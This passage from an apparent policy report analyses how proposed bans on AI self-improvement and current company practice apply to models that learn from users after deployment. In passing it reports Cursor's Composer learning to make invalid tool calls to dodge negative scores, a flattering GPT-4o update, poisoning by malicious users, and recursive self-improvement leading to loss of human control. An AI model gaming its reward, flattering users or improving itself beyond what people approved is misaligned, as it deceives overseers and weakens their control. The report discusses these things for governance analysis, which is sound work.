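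Personal adapters are cheap to store, and software to serve many of them from one model has existed since 2023. But training, fast memory, testing and upgrades add costs, and the benefit over a memory tool may be small, as it was in the OpenClaw-RL experiments. A company could reasonably decide that the revenue from an ordinary subscription doesn't justify the expense.

Expense is probably not the whole explanation, because no leading developer appears to sell a model that updates itself from the staff's daily work, even to large businesses that could easily pay for it. A bank with 5,000 programmers could share one adapter among them, which would cost little per person, supply far more data than any individual could, and let their requests use the same adapter in memory. GitHub's 2024 service came close to this. It trained on a customer's code and on how the customer's programmers responded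 to suggestions, but it retrained only periodically, when the customer started it, and included a quality check before each release. For large customers, the difficulty of making a model reliably better without supervision is a more likely obstacle than the price of running it.

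## What bans would require, compared with company practice

The large developers keep a model's weights fixed between releases. Several groups want governments to require some form of this restraint. Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves or their successors more capable until people lose control of them. Live learning has only a limited overlap with this. Claude's weights don't change when a programmer corrects it, yet Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude. A model that learned to write comments in Spanish would change itself without getting better at AI research.

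### The main proposals

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together leading scientists from China and the West, made the earliest of the main proposals at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Under its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

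This wording forbids improvement rather than change in general, and it doesn't mention weights. It requires people to help with the improvement as well as approve it. It also requires that the system be unable to improve itself alone, so a developer couldn't comply just by never letting it try. IDAIS would make developers prove that their systems stay within the rule, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proofs.

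In September 2025 two non-profit groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The call urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and no agreement appears to exist yet. It doesn't name specific red lines, but the organisers give examples in the FAQ on their page *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, including a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Unlike the Beijing wording, this doesn't require human assistance and covers only significant improvements. A developer would want to know how large an improvement has to be, and whether a long series of small ones counts.

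The campaign group ControlAI went further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs", with no obvious exception for improvements that humans approve. A critic argued that the condition would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that it would apply only to "found systems", which developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Another reader pointed out that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, because developers find their weights this way during training.

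The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that relies mainly on limiting the scale of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would ban runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, with inspectors checking that the approved runs used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The treaty would also ban research towards more capable general models, though people could go on using existing ones.

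The US bill closest to this subject is the Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna was planning in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Its effect on live learning would depend on how the law defined "self-improving". The definition might cover only a model that runs its own training, or it could extend to any product that gets better with use.

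Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a different bill in the same month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to MeriTalk, it would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. It would also create a new federal department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability, so it would affect live learning less than the pause would.

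The AI Kill Switch Act, from July, has a narrower purpose. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models the department considers too dangerous. A company could change a model's weights as often as it liked, as long as it could still turn the model off. None of these bills appears to have become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse.

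### The five arrangements under these rules

None of the main proposals forbids changing a model's weights in itself. The table shows how the wording of four of them would apply to the five ways of learning from users. It leaves out Khanna's bill because almost every answer would depend on the bill's definition of self-improvement.

| Arrangement | Beijing statement | ControlAI's condition | Global Call example | MIRI draft | Do companies do it now? |
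|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory feature | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Yes, widely |
| Periodic retraining | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden above $10^{24}$ operations | Yes, this is the normal method |
| Rapid retraining | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on how updates are counted | Cursor did in early 2026, but may have stopped |
| Individual weights | Allowed if people run the training, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed for one user, unclear for many | Only as adapters that customers choose to train |
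| Untested continuous learning | Probably forbidden | Forbidden if another AI supplies the scores | Forbidden if the gains are significant | Depends on how updates are counted | No, only in research prototypes |

The Beijing wording most clearly allows periodic retraining, because staff run the training and decide whether to release the result. It almost as clearly rules out untested continuous learning, because nobody approves the updates, though a developer might argue that it approved them all when it switched the system on. Memory features are harder to classify because "itself" could mean only the model or also its notes. If it includes the notes, an assistant that records a correction and does better the next day has improved itself.

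The result under MIRI's draft depends on arithmetic. Take a model that uses 50 billion weights for each token, and suppose that each five-hour update trains on two billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, one update needs

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{9}) = 6 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, far below the level that requires approval. If regulators added the updates together, however, the total would pass $10^{22}$ after 17 updates, or about three and a half days. It would pass $10^{24}$ after about 1,667 updates, or just under a year. If they also counted the training of the original model, many frontier models would be over the limit before their first update.

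Personal adapters raise the same question about what to add together. Training an adapter on a million tokens takes about four operations per active weight for each token, or $2 \times 10^{17}$ in total for this model, which is too little to need regulating. But 50,000 users' adapters would together take $10^{22}$ operations a month, and a company could argue that these were 50,000 tiny runs, not one large one.

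A treaty that stopped dangerous research might affect live learning before any of these limits did. Scher and colleagues worry that inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning could let a developer build a dangerous model with too little computation for inspectors to notice. A reliable method of continual learning might be one of these inventions, so research on designs like Google's Nested Learning could become illegal even though its experiments are small.

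### Applying the wording to Composer

Cursor's engineers designed the loop that updated Composer, chose its reward and twice had to rewrite that reward. Each new checkpoint then had to pass automated tests before release. Whether this would break the Beijing rule depends on whether the engineers or the model itself counts as having made the improvements.

On one reading, the engineers were improving Composer, using programmers' reactions as data much as developers use data in any other training run. Composer didn't decide what to learn from or alter the code that trained it, so it wasn't improving itself and the rule wouldn't apply. On another reading, the "AI system" includes the automated loop around the model. That larger system did improve itself several times a day, with a good deal of human help but apparently without a person approving each update.

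A regulator who took the broader view would have to decide whether people could approve the loop once, in advance. If they could, Cursor would be able to carry on almost unchanged. But that approval would also have covered the period when Composer was learning to make invalid tool calls to avoid negative scores, because this happened inside a loop that Cursor's engineers had set up and approved.

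Requiring human approval for every update would mean about five decisions a day at Cursor. A person could easily approve updates that often, but would have little to go on except automated test results. Waiting for a full safety evaluation each time would return Cursor to periodic retraining. The Beijing statement requires human approval without settling what would make it meaningful, a gap that *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) addresses.

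The word "significantly" in the Global Call's example creates a different problem, because a regulator who judged updates one at a time could miss a large improvement built up from many small ones. Cursor's A/B test found that 2.28% more of Composer's edits survived, which few people would call a significant improvement in an AI system's abilities. But if each update raised a model's score on some measure by just 0.1%, the score would be 2.4 times as high after 876 updates, which would take six months at Cursor's pace.

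If ControlAI's condition were read as a literal ban on AIs improving AIs, it could forbid much of the periodic retraining that developers do today while allowing Cursor's live training loop. Developers routinely use one model to grade another's answers or write its training examples before a release. In Cursor's loop, it's hard to identify an AI that was improving another if Composer's rewards came entirely from how programmers reacted to its work. OpenClaw-RL would clearly violate the ban, because it uses a second model to rate each reply and write hints for the first.

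### How far practice already complies

The large developers' products come close to what the Beijing statement requires. Their weights stay fixed between releases, and people decide when to release a new version. People also explicitly approved OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, but they judged poorly, giving more weight to the A/B test than to their colleagues' unease.

Company practice departs from the proposed bans by letting agents change how they work without changing their weights. Claude Code keeps its own notes, and other products revise a model's instructions. An agent that writes a small program for a repetitive job can also save and reuse it. People sometimes approve these changes one by one, but often they just turn the feature on.

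It would be hard to justify treating such changes as harmless just because they leave the weights alone. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, notes adapted a model to a single user about as fast as training did, so a rule limited to weights would forbid training but allow notes, even though the user could barely tell the two apart. Notes are still safer in some ways, because people can read and delete them.

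Company practice departs further from the bans inside the laboratories. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to develop themselves without people. The warning came in a blog post by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's Anthropic Institute, and Jack Clark, a company co-founder (Isidore 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*). They wrote that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control, and that the industry needed a "brake pedal". They may have been worried because the length of tasks that Anthropic's models could reliably finish alone had been doubling about every four months, according to company figures cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year.

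All of this can happen while every model that the public uses stays frozen. A frozen model can write training code, design experiments and grade its successor's answers. Thousands of copies can do this in parallel without learning anything from the work. If a ban aims to prevent recursive self-improvement, a company's decision not to train on users' chats within hours of receiving them does very little to meet that aim.

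Developers can still argue that they comply with the Beijing wording, because their staff choose what to train and take part in the work. That argument gets weaker as the staff do less. If AI agents proposed 1,000 changes to a training run in a week, an engineer who spent one minute approving each would have explicitly approved them all in about 17 hours, without understanding most of them.

Some researchers would rather keep people involved for their own sake. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people. This would satisfy the requirement for human assistance, and they think it is also easier to achieve. But they don't rely on a ban, so the collaboration would last only as long as researchers found it useful. A company that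 could make faster progress without its human researchers would be under pressure to work without them.

### Restraint that companies can withdraw

A company can take back a written promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Four months later, it was telling the industry to build a way to slow or stop AI development. Critics cited the decision to drop the commitments in a November statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

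The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks that stopping alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole US paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. One company would presumably gain less, since its American rivals would continue. The usual argument for a binding rule is that each developer might accept a limit, but only if it applied to everyone.

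Keeping weights fixed is a weaker restraint than the commitments Anthropic dropped, which were at least public, so people noticed when Anthropic dropped them. No large developer appears to have promised not to use live learning. A developer could therefore begin tomorrow without breaking its word, although European and Californian rules might require it to report the change.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is closer in spirit to the proposed bans. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported in THE Journal. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. These limits are serious, but a model could obey them and still learn from its users every five hours, so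 the code wouldn't amount to a ban on self-modification. Microsoft was also not yet using the draft in training and planned to revise it before it guided development from 2027, and the company can change it again after that because it wrote the code for its own models.

Voluntary policies also don't cover every company. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept their commitment. None of these policies could bind a start-up that hadn't joined the agreement.

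Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company's weights are fixed. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees only its replies, which can change even if the weights don't, because of new instructions or a new memory tool. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that there is little transparency about how often developers update their models. An inspector with access to a company's computers could take a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and later check that the running copy still matched it. For a frozen model, one fingerprint would be enough until the next release.

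Live learning would make that inspection much harder. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would first establish whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. In a system like OpenClaw-RL, the same service answers users while training on their replies. Inspectors could no longer treat training as a sign that something was wrong, so they would have to work out what each update was for. A government that wanted to enforce limits on training might therefore want to ban live learning even if it considered the practice fairly safe.

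### Whether to make the restraint compulsory

Supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that it would sacrifice very little. No large developer sells a general-purpose model that learns continuously while in use, and Cursor's measured gains were a few percent. A rule that applied only to untested continuous learning would not remove any major product from the market.

A more broadly worded ban would quickly become harder for developers to meet. If it covered the use of AI graders in ordinary training, developers would have to redesign how they build models. MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ operations would stop new frontier models altogether. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful abilities and impose costs on industry, but they think the alternative is worse. The treaty would therefore require more than companies already do.

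The fact that companies already abstain is also an argument against a ban, because it suggests the ban is redundant. If developers avoid live learning because it makes models forget, because testing each update is impractical, or because it offers little benefit over a file of notes, a law would forbid something that nobody was about to do. Governments would still have to pay for inspectors, and developers would have to pay for lawyers. Rules on re-testing and data protection already give regulators some way to object if a company adopts live learning.

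This argument holds only as long as the obstacles last, and most of them are technical or commercial problems that investors are paying people to solve. In his newsletter, Clark describes Noeri, a company that has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning after deployment. Its founders have worked on test-time training, which adjusts a model while it is being used, and on methods that use a model as its own teacher. They complain that most AI is "trained once and then frozen". If they succeed, the large developers will face a competitor with an obvious advantage and will have a good reason to follow.

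That prospect is the best reason to make a rule soon. Legislators would find it much easier to restrict a product that doesn't exist than one that millions of people rely on. Some users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests how hard people might fight to keep a model they had trained themselves. Developers could also overcome the technical obstacles before they solve the safety problems. For example, a method that prevented forgetting would make live learning more useful but wouldn't stop a malicious user from poisoning the model.

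Legislating early is risky because lawmakers have to guess what form the technology will take. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks continual learning at scale is still fairly distant for frontier models. A law written now would probably be based on today's distinction between fixed weights and written notes. If memory features provided most of what people wanted, it would regulate the wrong thing.

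Broad wording avoids that mistake but can restrict too much. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay in an online forum, suggests restricting any AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop. This would cover both notes and weights, and would seem to forbid an assistant from remembering, without a new round of training, that the Madrid programmer's team writes its comments in Spanish. The essay concedes that no system is completely free of such feedback. A developer could hardly have a person supervise every preference users expressed, so a rule this broad might end harmless personalisation while doing nothing about AI-assisted research that a person nominally supervised.

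The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several narrower rules, none of them fully developed. Regulators could require a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it drifted too far. They could make companies keep detailed logs of what a model had learned in use, which would help investigators after an accident. Or they could replace one-off approval with continuous monitoring. These rules would have allowed Composer's loop under conditions, without requiring a regulator to decide whether Composer was improving "itself".

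Wilf-Townsend similarly asks whether a law could permit some kinds of learning but not others, and suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change. He also warns that if each user has her own version of a model, an inspector who monitors it closely will learn a good deal about her. To show a problem with liability, he imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally against clients. She caused the change without intending it or knowing how to detect it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled what the model learned.

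A proposal from the think tank IFP targets AI research rather than products. Policymakers would identify the kinds of automated research that could be most dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing models. Helping a bank's assistant learn from the bank's programmers could count as a new application, so governments might encourage some live learning under this approach.

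The most valuable part of the Beijing rule covers AI systems that create new systems of similar or greater ability, which seems closer to the danger that most of the bans are meant to prevent. A company can break that part of the rule without changing the weights of any model the public uses. Live learning from users has its own risks, particularly poisoning and the loss of tested behaviour, but limits on drift and requirements to re-test would address those more directly than a ban on self-improvement.
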